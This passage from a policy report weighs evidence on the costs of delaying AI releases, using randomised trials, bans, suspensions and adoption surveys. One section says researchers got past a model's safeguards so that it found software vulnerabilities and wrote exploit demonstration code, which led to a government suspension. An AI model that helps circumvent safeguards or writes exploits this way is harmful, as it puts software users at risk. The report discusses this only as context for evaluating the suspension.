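Measuring how long each task takes has also become harder, because a programmer may start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or a fixed set of tasks that participants cannot choose. It could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. Programmers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more might refuse to take part.

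The ten returning programmers provide rare but weak evidence of how much newer AI tools improve on older ones. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI took an estimated 119 minutes with the tools of early 2025 and 82 minutes with those of late 2025, or 31% less. The two confidence intervals overlap, and better tools may not explain the whole difference. The first estimate covers all 16 programmers, while the second covers only the ten who returned, who had also had more practice with AI by then.

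### AI tutors in schools and universities

People who favour fast release often point to education, because an AI tutor costs much less than a good human one. Three trials published in 2026 tested AI tutors in ordinary classes, with very different results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed struggling pupils in Tennessee for two years. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied undergraduates at the University of Maryland.

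Education researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A student in the middle of the class moves to about the 60th percentile with a gain of 0.26 SD, or to about the 36th with a loss of 0.37 SD.

| Trial | Students | How they used the AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI | 1,763 pupils in 48 classes | In pairs, in lessons that a teacher planned and led | +0.26 SD in maths (interval: 0.03 to 0.49) |
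| Oreopoulos and Low | Pupils below grade level in 18 schools | By choice, during daily practice on Khan Academy | +0.06 to +0.08 SD in maths per school year |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 undergraduates with 30 instructors | By choice, through the course website | −0.37 SD in final grades, among sections of the same course |

In Sierra Leone, Google asked teachers to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Each teacher introduced the topic, had pupils work through it with Gemini, and then led a class discussion. Classes averaged about 15 hours of use, more than the 12 that Google requested. Pupils asked directly for answers in only 5% of conversations, and Gemini mostly replied with guiding questions.

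Google and Fab AI acknowledge that the result is the combined effect of tablets, pair work, planned lessons and AI. Pupils who were already good at maths gained more. Google makes Gemini and so has an interest in the outcome, but it hired Oxford MeasurEd to write the tests and score them without knowing who had used Gemini. About four-fifths of the enrolled pupils (1,423) took both tests, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economic experiments.

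The Tennessee pupils practised maths on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with an AI tutor called Khanmigo one click away. Nearly all (96%) tried it at least once, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days, and pupils consulted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but pupils' use of it did not detectably change.

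Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without AI, so the practice itself may account for them. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan emphasises the estimate of 0.14 SD for pupils who took part for a full year. As Khan Academy's founder, he has an interest in the larger number, but he had also told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tutor was a "non-event" for most students.

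*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the provost at Maryland wanted evidence before giving an AI assistant to all 40,000 students. In autumn 2025, 15 of 30 instructors were therefore randomly assigned to add the assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to their courses. Students in those courses got lower grades than students in the other courses, and they participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments (−0.90 SD). About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 11% were for practice or test preparation.

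The size of this loss is hard to believe. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it in only one session. If these users alone caused the 0.29 SD fall in grades across all courses, they must have lost an average of 0.29/0.15, or about 1.9 SD, which would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. One or two sessions with a chatbot could hardly do that. Some other difference between the two sets of instructors may explain the result, and with only 30 instructors such differences can easily arise by chance. The estimate for all courses is also not statistically significant at the usual level.

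The assistant had a tutor mode that guided students towards an answer, but by default it answered directly, and only two instructors had tutor mode on at the end of the term. The trial therefore provides little evidence about AI tutoring. It does give some reason to doubt that adding a chatbot to a university's website is enough to make students learn more.

The most obvious difference between the Sierra Leone trial and the other two is teachers' involvement. The comparison groups also differed. Many of the Tennessee pupils without Khanmigo were practising on other maths software, while the comparison classes in Sierra Leone had ordinary lessons. Oreopoulos and Low observe in their review of earlier research that software tends to help more where it replaces weak teaching.

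A larger university trial supports the idea that teachers matter. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors in applied science and mathematics courses designed their own AI tools for 7,200 students in total. The tools included practice tutors, coaching agents and simulated business meetings. Scores in exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 SD (interval 0.06 to 0.59), though students were no more engaged or satisfied.

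In this trial, instructors were randomly assigned to introduce their class's tool at once or wait one term, so Li and colleagues came close to measuring the harm from slow adoption. Students who took a course during the wait learned less, and most of them will never take it again. However, their instructors were waiting to use any AI at all. If a developer had only postponed its next model by a term, the instructors could have built much the same tools with the current one.

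Trials disagree about whether limits on an AI tutor help students. Oreopoulos and Low cite work by Bastani and colleagues, who gave high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4. The students solved more practice problems but then did worse in an exam without AI. A version that gave only hints avoided this harm. By contrast, *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found, in a trial of 334 university students, that an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD overall and that students who could use it freely scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to read the textbook first.

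AI can also harm students who never use it. FutureEd, an education think tank, reports that in a trial that gave the AI assistant to teachers, their students felt less motivated, and students of the weaker teachers scored lower in their final exams. Alp Sungu, who led the research, suspects some teachers relied too heavily on AI.

### Help with hazardous biology

In most of developers' tests for dangerous biological abilities, the model answers questions on its own. A randomised trial can show whether access to the model makes a person more capable.

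*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human guidance on a series of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

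Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few succeeded that the data fit anything from a large reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks to get a more precise figure. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

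Novices gained much more in a trial run entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The reported increase of 4.16 times (interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, so it is slightly larger than the ratio of these percentages. AI evidently helps novices answer biology questions more than it helps them do laboratory work, at least with the models of 2025. Someone who judged the danger only from computer-based tests would probably have overestimated it.

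Neither result provides much evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues published theirs in February, almost six months after the laboratory work ended, and developers have released several generations of models since. A six-week delay would be too short even for the eight weeks of laboratory work. To get such evidence before release, a developer would have to start the trial with an unfinished version of the model or give a vetted group access for several months.

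The laboratory trial used models without classifiers, so it measures the danger that remains if classifiers fail, or if a developer publishes the weights and users remove the protections. It does not measure how well safeguards work. To estimate the effect of an extra month of work on classifiers, researchers could compare the same model with the classifier from before and after that month. Many participants would have to try to get around the safeguards, as a real attacker would.

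### What a newer model adds

Nearly all these trials compare AI with no AI, but a delayed release leaves people with the previous model. During the trial in Sierra Leone, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro on 18 November 2025, less than three weeks before the trial ended. The trial can't show how the pupils would have been affected if Google had waited until after it ended, because every class with Gemini changed models on the same day.

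Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, came closer to comparing models directly. In summer 2026 they randomly assigned 2,383 people to an hour with a human tutor, an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, or unrelated videos. Everyone answered practice questions for the GRE, an exam for entry to American graduate schools, before and after. AI tutoring raised scores by about six percentage points more than the videos did (interval 4.1 to 8.2), and on average the AI tutors were statistically equivalent to the human tutors.

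Six AI tutors also matched the human tutors individually. One was Gemma 4 31B, a small model with downloadable weights, which cost about 7 cents a session. The most expensive, GPT-5.5 Pro, cost $21.24 a session, but its students gained about as much as those taught by Gemini 3.5 Flash, which cost a twentieth as much. Expert tutors clearly preferred some models' lesson plans to others', but several models whose plans got low ratings still taught as well as a human. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that quick replies helped, since students of the faster tutors wrote more messages.

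For an hour of exam practice, then, people would lose little by waiting for a better model. This may not hold for programming, where a stronger model can finish jobs that a weaker one cannot. The equivalence test also counted differences of up to about four percentage points as equivalent, and each AI tutor taught fewer than about 200 sessions, too few to detect a modest advantage. Handshake AI, the company that ran the study, did not test whether the learning lasted. A longer study would have cost more, and the models might have been out of date by publication.

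Detecting small differences between models takes large trials. As a rule of thumb, a simple trial needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. If AI improves results by 0.25 SD over no AI, a trial needs 256 people per group to detect the gain. If a new model adds another 0.05 SD, a trial comparing it with the old model needs 6,400 per group. Trials need even more people if researchers assign whole classes or offices instead of individuals.

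Few researchers can recruit that many people, but a developer with millions of users could. During a staged release, it could randomly give half the applicants the new model immediately and the other half six weeks later, and compare their work in the meantime. Nobody would have to work without AI, so fewer people would refuse to take part than in METR's trials. Comparing users would still not measure harm to third parties.

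A trial of single tasks also can't measure how much a whole firm gains. A programmer who finishes a change in 18% less time may still wait just as long for a colleague to check it, and a firm that gives everyone AI may reorganise its work in ways that such a trial would miss. Studies of bans, suspensions and company rollouts come closer to measuring firm-wide effects because these events change access for many people at once, although the people affected are seldom chosen at random.

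## What happened when access was cut off or rolled out

Italian programmers lost ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023, and programmers worldwide lost Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. Neither group chose the timing, so researchers could treat both events as natural experiments. Company rollouts do the reverse, giving some employees a new tool while others go without it.

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. If output falls by 10% among Italian programmers after a ban and by 4% among French programmers in the same weeks, the method attributes the 6-point difference to the ban. It assumes that Italian output would otherwise have fallen by 4% too. A public holiday in only one country could make that assumption false.

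### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority found that ChatGPT broke privacy law, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI added age checks and gave people a way to object to the use of their data for training. The ban is useful to researchers because it came without warning, so nobody could prepare for it. But Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, or reach ChatGPT through a VPN, which hides the user's location.

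*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) came out within three weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Searches for VPNs also rose in Italy, and they thought the developers had probably spent the two days getting around the ban.

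The fall was only in how often developers published "releases", packaged versions of a program for other people to download. Developers who listed an employer or other organisation normally published a release on about 2.4% of days, and the ban cut this by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity did not detectably fall, and developers who listed no organisation showed no effect on any measure. The main comparison covered four measures for each group, and only one of the eight results was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even if the ban had no effect, eight independent tests would produce at least one such result about a third of the time.

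Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced this study with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covers more than 36,000 GitHub users, so the 50% figure is out of date. They compared the four working days before the ban with the first four after it began and found no significant change in overall output, but Italians closed about a third fewer "issues" (reports of bugs and other tasks). Less experienced users (those who had joined GitHub since 2017) were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban. Project owners also accepted more of their code.

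Early ChatGPT often gave bad programming advice, which may explain why beginners did better without it. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and users missed the errors 39% of the time. They add that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction. The agents of 2026 can run and test their own code, so bad advice is probably much less of a problem with them.

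Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found that the same ban reduced productivity. They followed 88,022 open-source developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. They measured productivity by counting the projects developers started and the changes they saved or proposed. Losing ChatGPT reduced this count by 6.4%, and the drop was largest among beginners. The average Italian developer made about six such contributions a week, so the loss was about one and a half contributions over the whole ban. Developers also took up fewer new programming languages during the ban, and they reviewed and discussed more of each other's work once ChatGPT was back.

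The length of the studies may explain much of the disagreement. Bonabi and colleagues point out that programmers work in cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback, and that four days may cover only part of a cycle. A beginner without ChatGPT might finish more small jobs at first and then get stuck on a harder one the following week. The beginners' gain in the shorter study shrank after two days, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

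The studies also measured output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a person had produced anything that day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted contributions. A programmer who went from ten changes a day to eight would lower only the second measure. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kreitmeir and Raschky got broadly similar results when they used counts.

All these figures are averages that include people who never used ChatGPT and people who got around the ban, so the loss to someone who relied on ChatGPT and had no substitute would be larger. For example, if a third of developers were in that position and the rest lost nothing, an average loss of 6.4% would mean the affected third lost about 19% each.

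### Italian share prices

Investors seemed to take the ban much more seriously. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, matched 228 Italian companies with 228 similar companies elsewhere in Europe. They classed companies in information and professional services as highly exposed to generative AI, because it could help with more of their work. During the ban, the exposed Italian companies' shares returned 8.7% less than expected from the comparison with the rest of Europe. New and small companies did about 7% worse than old and large ones.

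A month without ChatGPT could hardly cost a company 8.7% of its value. If a company is worth 15 times its yearly profit, losing a whole month's profit would reduce its value by only about 0.6%, and a fall of 8.7% equals almost 16 months of profit. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban may have damaged investors' confidence in the long-term prospects of these companies, whose shares did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned.

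Some of the 8.7% also reflects events outside Italy. In the other European countries, exposed companies' shares outperformed other companies' shares by 4.7%, so within Italy exposed companies did only about 4% worse than the rest. The overall Italian stock market showed no significant reaction.

The version published in a journal two years later, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on financial analysts instead, and its abstract does not mention the fall in share prices. It reports that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, and that the ban made forecasts less accurate. Bertomeu had told WashU, his university, that the original findings showed what could go wrong when regulators acted without weighing costs and benefits. If investors were reacting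 to uncertainty about future rules, though, the lesson applies more to sudden bans with no end date than to a delay of known length.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The June 2026 suspension is a much closer match for a delayed release, because people lost the newest model but kept the previous one. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time,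 so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this added little danger. When the company tested older and weaker models, many found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code.

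Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. For the first week, subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on it.

If Anthropic is right about the older models, the suspension prevented little harm, since attackers could have got the same help elsewhere. The company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, so other researchers can repeat the test. Whether the suspension did much harm to users depends on how much worse off they were with Opus 4.8.

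### How much programmers lost without Fable 5

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) measured this loss among programmers on GitHub. Programmers propose a change to a project by opening a "pull request", and someone with control over the project merges the change if it is acceptable. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, records which model helped to write the code, and some pull requests include that record in their public description. Hua used these records to find 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 programmers who used Opus 4.8 and had no recorded use of Fable 5.

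The main outcome was the merge rate, the percentage of pull requests merged within seven days. Hua compared the rate during the suspension with the rate before and after it, when Fable 5 was available, and used the comparison group to adjust for changes that affected everyone. The merge rate was an estimated 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 (interval −1.4 to +4.3), which is not statistically significant. Yet Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8.

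Programmers stopped using Fable 5 when they lost access. The share of the first group's pull requests in the data that named it fell from 82% before the suspension to less than 1% during it, and rose to only 27% after Fable 5 returned. Because many pull requests were made without Fable 5 even when it was available, Hua also estimated the effect on those made with it. The estimate was 2.7 points (interval −2.6 to +8.0).

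The programmers who lost Fable 5 did not slow down either. They each opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before its release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, including those without a model's name. At five a day, a programmer would open 95 in 19 days. If the 1.4-point effect applied to all 95, each programmer would have merged between one and two fewer pull requests because of losing Fable 5, or about four fewer at the top of the interval.

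Hua also studied five releases of new Claude models in 2026, using 1,208 cases in which a programmer switched to the new model. The new models scored between 5 and 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than the ones they replaced, but the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2) from the week before the release to the week after. In a similar comparison over six releases, switching raised the number of merged pull requests per week by 2.4% (interval −4.9% to +10.2%). These programmers chose to switch, so this is weaker causal evidence than the suspension. But people who switch quickly may also be better at using new tools, which should have made the new models look better.

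The merge rate is a poor measure of how useful Fable 5 was because the rate had little room to rise. Programmers who went on to use Fable 5 already had a merge rate of about 93% before the release. In the comparison of new releases, 84% of the people who switched had every pull request merged in the week before, so their merge rate could not increase.

Programmers also merged their own work in 95% of a sample of 2,019 pull requests, and 90% of the sample had no approval from anyone else. The typical wait was under half an hour. A merge therefore shows that the programmer was satisfied, but not that the code was good. A bank that requires a second engineer to check every change might notice a difference in quality that doesn't appear in these figures.

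Hua also found no increase in the share of pull requests merged within an hour, although at about 75% it had plenty of room to rise. Switching to a newer model did not reduce the share that failed automated checks either. Limited room to improve is therefore unlikely to fully explain why the results stayed flat. But none of these measures shows how much time programmers saved or how difficult their work was.

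A small change in the merge rate can be worth a lot if the extra jobs are hard. Suppose a programmer gives an agent 100 jobs, and both the old model and the new one can do 95 of them. Of the other five, the old model can do one and the new model can do three. The merge rate rises only from 96% to 98%, but the two extra jobs might each have taken the programmer a week by hand.

Fable 5 does seem much better at hard jobs. It completed 16.1% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real remote work, to a professional standard. That was about double Opus 4.8's score, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Hua suspects that programmers mostly give agents jobs that the older model can already do. They may need months to learn what else they can hand over, and they had only three days with Fable 5 before they lost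 it. A delayed release also postpones that learning, so some of the lost productivity could appear later than the period Hua studied, which was the two weeks after the suspension.

The data also cover only a small part of programming. Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests on public GitHub name the model in their description, and the study does not cover companies' private code. The period after the suspension was unusual because it included a usage limit, a stricter classifier, an American public holiday and the release of another Claude model. Some programmers may have saved Fable 5 for particular jobs during that time.

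As a placebo test, Hua compared the suspension with the two weeks before Fable 5 came out. Nobody had the model in either period, so the difference between the groups should have stayed about the same. It changed by −2.6 points (interval −6.2 to +1.1), which is compatible with no change but larger than the 1.4-point effect, so differences of that size could easily be noise. In one of many alternative analyses, which included all the programmers' pull requests and gave each programmer equal weight, Fable 5 did have a statistically significant effect of 3.6 points.

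Hua's study is therefore good evidence that losing the newest model for 19 days did not greatly reduce how much everyday code programmers finished. It is much weaker evidence about difficult work or time saved, and it does not cover other occupations.

### Company rollouts

When a company introduces a tool gradually, researchers can compare employees who already have it with colleagues who are still waiting. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond did this in an early study of an AI assistant for customer-support agents. According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the assistant increased the number of problems agents solved per hour by about 14%, with smaller gains for highly skilled agents. Like most of the randomised trials, their study compared working with AI to working without it.

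AI can slow down skilled workers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. The least skilled fifth of agents replied about 12% faster when they used AI. The most skilled fifth replied about 9% more slowly, and their customers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to contact the company again within ten minutes. A company that sees this pattern would do better to give the tool to its less skilled agents first than to everyone immediately.

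Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied two much newer tools, Claude Code and Copilot CLI, which are agents that programmers control by typing commands. Microsoft's engineers began using them widely in early 2026. The researchers identified active engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January and tracked their output until 29 April.

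The researchers used a synthetic control to estimate what these engineers would have done without the agents. They divided engineers who never used either agent into ten groups and found the combination of the groups' outputs that best matched the adopters' output over the previous 15 months. They then used that combination to predict the adopters' output after the rollout. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests per day than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

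The main weakness is that engineers chose whether to use the agents. Murphy-Hill and colleagues ran a placebo test using October 2025 as a fake rollout date and found almost no effect (−1.1%, interval −10.6% to +8.6%), so adopters were probably not already pulling ahead of other engineers. But some may have tried the agents in January because they had a lot of code to write that month, and the placebo test could not detect that.

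The same problem affects the study's finding that engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used the agents on at least five days than in weeks when they did not use them at all. Engineers may use agents more in weeks when they have more code to write or the work is easier. Agents may also encourage people to divide their work into smaller pull requests, which would raise the count without producing more software. The researchers acknowledge that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns the maker of Copilot CLI.

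The Microsoft study is still useful for thinking about delay because the engineers had already been able to use Copilot in their code editors for several years. The 24% is therefore an estimate of what command-line agents added to older AI tools.

Starting late may also slow adoption afterward. Engineers were much more likely to try Copilot CLI if people in nearby teams had recently used it. If they were learning from each other, a firm that introduces agents two months late may still be behind after everyone has access. But people in nearby teams also do similar work, so they might have started at about the same time anyway.

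### Having AI and having the newest model

The effects vary a great deal with what people had as an alternative.

| Study | What people gained or lost | What they had otherwise | Estimated benefit of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | An AI assistant for customer support | No assistant | 14% more problems solved per hour |
| Bonabi and colleagues | ChatGPT in 2023 | Copilot, other chatbots or a VPN | 6.4% more contributions |
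| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Command-line agents in 2026 | Copilot in code editors | 24% more merged pull requests |
| Hua, suspension | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Merge rate 1.4 points higher (not significant) |
| Hua, new releases | A newer Claude model | The previous Claude model | 2.4% more merged pull requests per week (not significant) |

Comparisons of one Claude model with the next are the best guide to how much working time a release delay would waste. Hua also cites a trial by Merali, which found that each year of progress in AI models reduced the time people needed for professional tasks by about 8%. If a developer releases a new model every three months, each release would reduce that time by about 2%. A six-week delay would therefore waste about 2% of a full-time worker's 240 hours, or about five hours.

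By contrast, suppose a firm waits six weeks to give its programmers their first command-line agents. If the agents would raise output by 24%, each programmer loses the equivalent of about 58 hours' work, roughly twelve times as much. The true difference may be smaller, because the Microsoft figure comes from people keen enough to adopt the agents in the first week.

These averages could badly understate the loss from delaying an unusually important release. Most new models do familiar jobs slightly better, but occasionally one makes a new kind of tool practical, as the models behind command-line agents did. Programmers would have lost much more than five hours each if those models had been delayed. Hua's results suggest that a developer cannot identify such a release from its benchmark score alone, since gains of up to 18 points produced no detectable increase in finished work.

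## Adoption surveys and productivity statistics

A firm starts to gain from a new model once the developer has released it and the firm is ready to use it. Suppose the developer releases a model in August instead of June. A software company that was ready in June loses two months of benefits, but a hospital that won't finish retraining its staff until October loses nothing, because it couldn't have used the model before then.

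The hospital can avoid losing time to a release delay only if it can retrain its staff on an older model. If it needs the new model to begin retraining, and retraining takes four months, a two-month release delay postpones its gains by two months. Slow adoption therefore keeps the harm from a release delay small only when firms can do most of their preparation in advance. Surveys and productivity statistics can't show whether a particular firm can do so, but they give a rough idea of how much work most firms still have to do to put the models they already have to use.

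### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to 4 October 2026. Among firms with 250 or more employees, 40.7% had used AI, up from about 30% in February. The rate was 33.5% at firms with 100 to 249 employees and between 21% and 24% at firms with fewer than 50. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in the spring about 40% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 14% of retailers.

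Older Census figures are much lower, mainly because the question was narrower. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", so a furniture maker that used it only to write advertisements could answer no. About 12% of the largest firms said yes to that question in September 2025. The new question covers any business function. Allen (2026) found in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that when the wording changed, reported use rose 159% among manufacturers but only 47% in professional services.

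The wording changed again in October 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The new wording seems to have made little difference. In the Census results tabulated in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the rate for all firms was 24.6% just before the change, 24.2% just after it, and then 25.0%.

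In the same table, the rate for mid-November 2025 is 17.3%, so it rose by about one percentage point every six weeks. It kept rising while Claude Fable 5 was suspended, from 20.6% in the two weeks to 14 June to 21.7% in the two weeks to 28 June. But a firm that switched back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would have answered yes both times, so the survey can measure how quickly firms start using AI but not how quickly they take up a new model.

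### Why other measures are higher

Payment records give a higher rate. Ramp, which handles other companies' spending, counts a customer as an adopter if it pays for an AI product during the month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of Ramp's customers were adopters by that measure in September 2026. Ramp's customers are not a representative sample of American firms, and some may pay for subscriptions that nobody uses. Payment records can also undercount adoption, because they miss free tools and AI features built into other software (FRED Blog, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*, 2026).

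Surveys of executives give the highest adoption rates. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta estimated from one such survey that 78% of American workers had an employer that used AI, while the Census Bureau found that only 18% of firms used it. Allen thinks the biggest reason for the gap is probably that the first figure counts workers and the second counts firms. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workforce. If 99 firms with ten workers each don't use AI and one firm with 1,000 workers does, only 1% of firms use it, but about half of workers have an employer that does.

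This can't be the main reason, though. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Haltiwanger, Pande and colleagues (2026) weighted the Census results for the same winter by employment, and the rate rose only from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. Allen offers other possible explanations. People who answer the Census survey may mention only substantial uses, and about one in ten doesn't know whether the firm uses AI. Senior executives may also feel pressure to say their firms use it.

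| What was counted | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | To 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same, for firms with 250 or more employees | Six surveys to 4 October 2026 | 40.7% |
| US workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Ramp customers that paid for AI | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| US workers whose employer uses AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |
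| People in a McKinsey survey whose organisation regularly uses AI | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

All these measures count a firm that uses AI to draft a few emails the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around it. Most adopters are closer to the first. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that in a more detailed Census survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 64% of firms that used AI had changed nothing about their business to do so. Another 15% had trained staff, and 15% had built new workflows. Among firms using generative AI, 85% used it to write or edit documents and emails, and 13% used it for coding.

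### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had not affected productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, about half from higher output (0.8%) and half from having fewer employees (0.7%). American executives expected a gain of 2.25%.

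These small numbers are compatible with the gains of 14% or 24% in studies of individual workplaces. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If everyone in a firm did the same in a 40-hour week, and got 25% more done in those hours, total output would rise by 1.5/40 × 25%, or about 0.9%. For now, firms could gain much more by using AI for more of their work than by getting slightly more out of each hour of use.

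Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 American finance executives in late 2025 and found larger effects. They asked how much AI had changed each firm's revenue and employment, and took the difference as the change in productivity. For example, large firms expected AI to raise revenue by 1.8% and cut employment by 0.7% in 2026, which would raise revenue per worker by about 2.5%. Across all firms, the average productivity gain was 0.6% in 2025, and executives expected a gain of 1.8% in 2026.

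Firms that had invested in AI to develop products or reach customers tended to report larger gains. Some of those gains may have been revenue taken from competitors. If one bank uses AI to win another bank's customers, its revenue per worker rises while its rival's falls, so the economy as a whole may gain very little.

Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues reported that AI had raised output per worker by about 2% in 2025, roughly three times as much as their revenue and employment figures implied. The researchers think revenue probably lags behind real improvements. The executives could also be mistaken, like the programmers in METR's first trial who believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Revenue figures for 2026 will help decide between these explanations, because the executives expected the missing gains to appear that year.

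Both surveys predate the strongest models of 2026. Fable 5 came out that June, and even Microsoft's engineers did not use command-line agents widely until early 2026. The finding that nine in ten firms saw no effect is therefore good evidence about the chatbots and assistants of 2023 to 2025, but not about agents that can finish a day's work on their own.

Executives may still have foreseen some of this. Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own adoption. In the winter of 2025–26, firms' answers to the Census Bureau implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, and by July about 21.5% were. Predicting AI's effect on sales is harder, and nobody can check the three-year forecasts until about the end of 2028.

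### Investment and efficiency

AI can raise a country's output in two ways. Companies build data centres, and their spending counts as output during construction. Firms may also use AI to produce more with the same workers and equipment. Only the second way depends directly on people having access to a model.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates the first effect with the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. Spending on data centres and the equipment in them has reached about $840 billion a year. Furman explains that this spending has risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP), but imported equipment accounts for about 1% of GDP. Imports don't add to American output, so the building boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The boom in share prices has made people richer and more willing to spend, which brings the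 total to about 0.6%.

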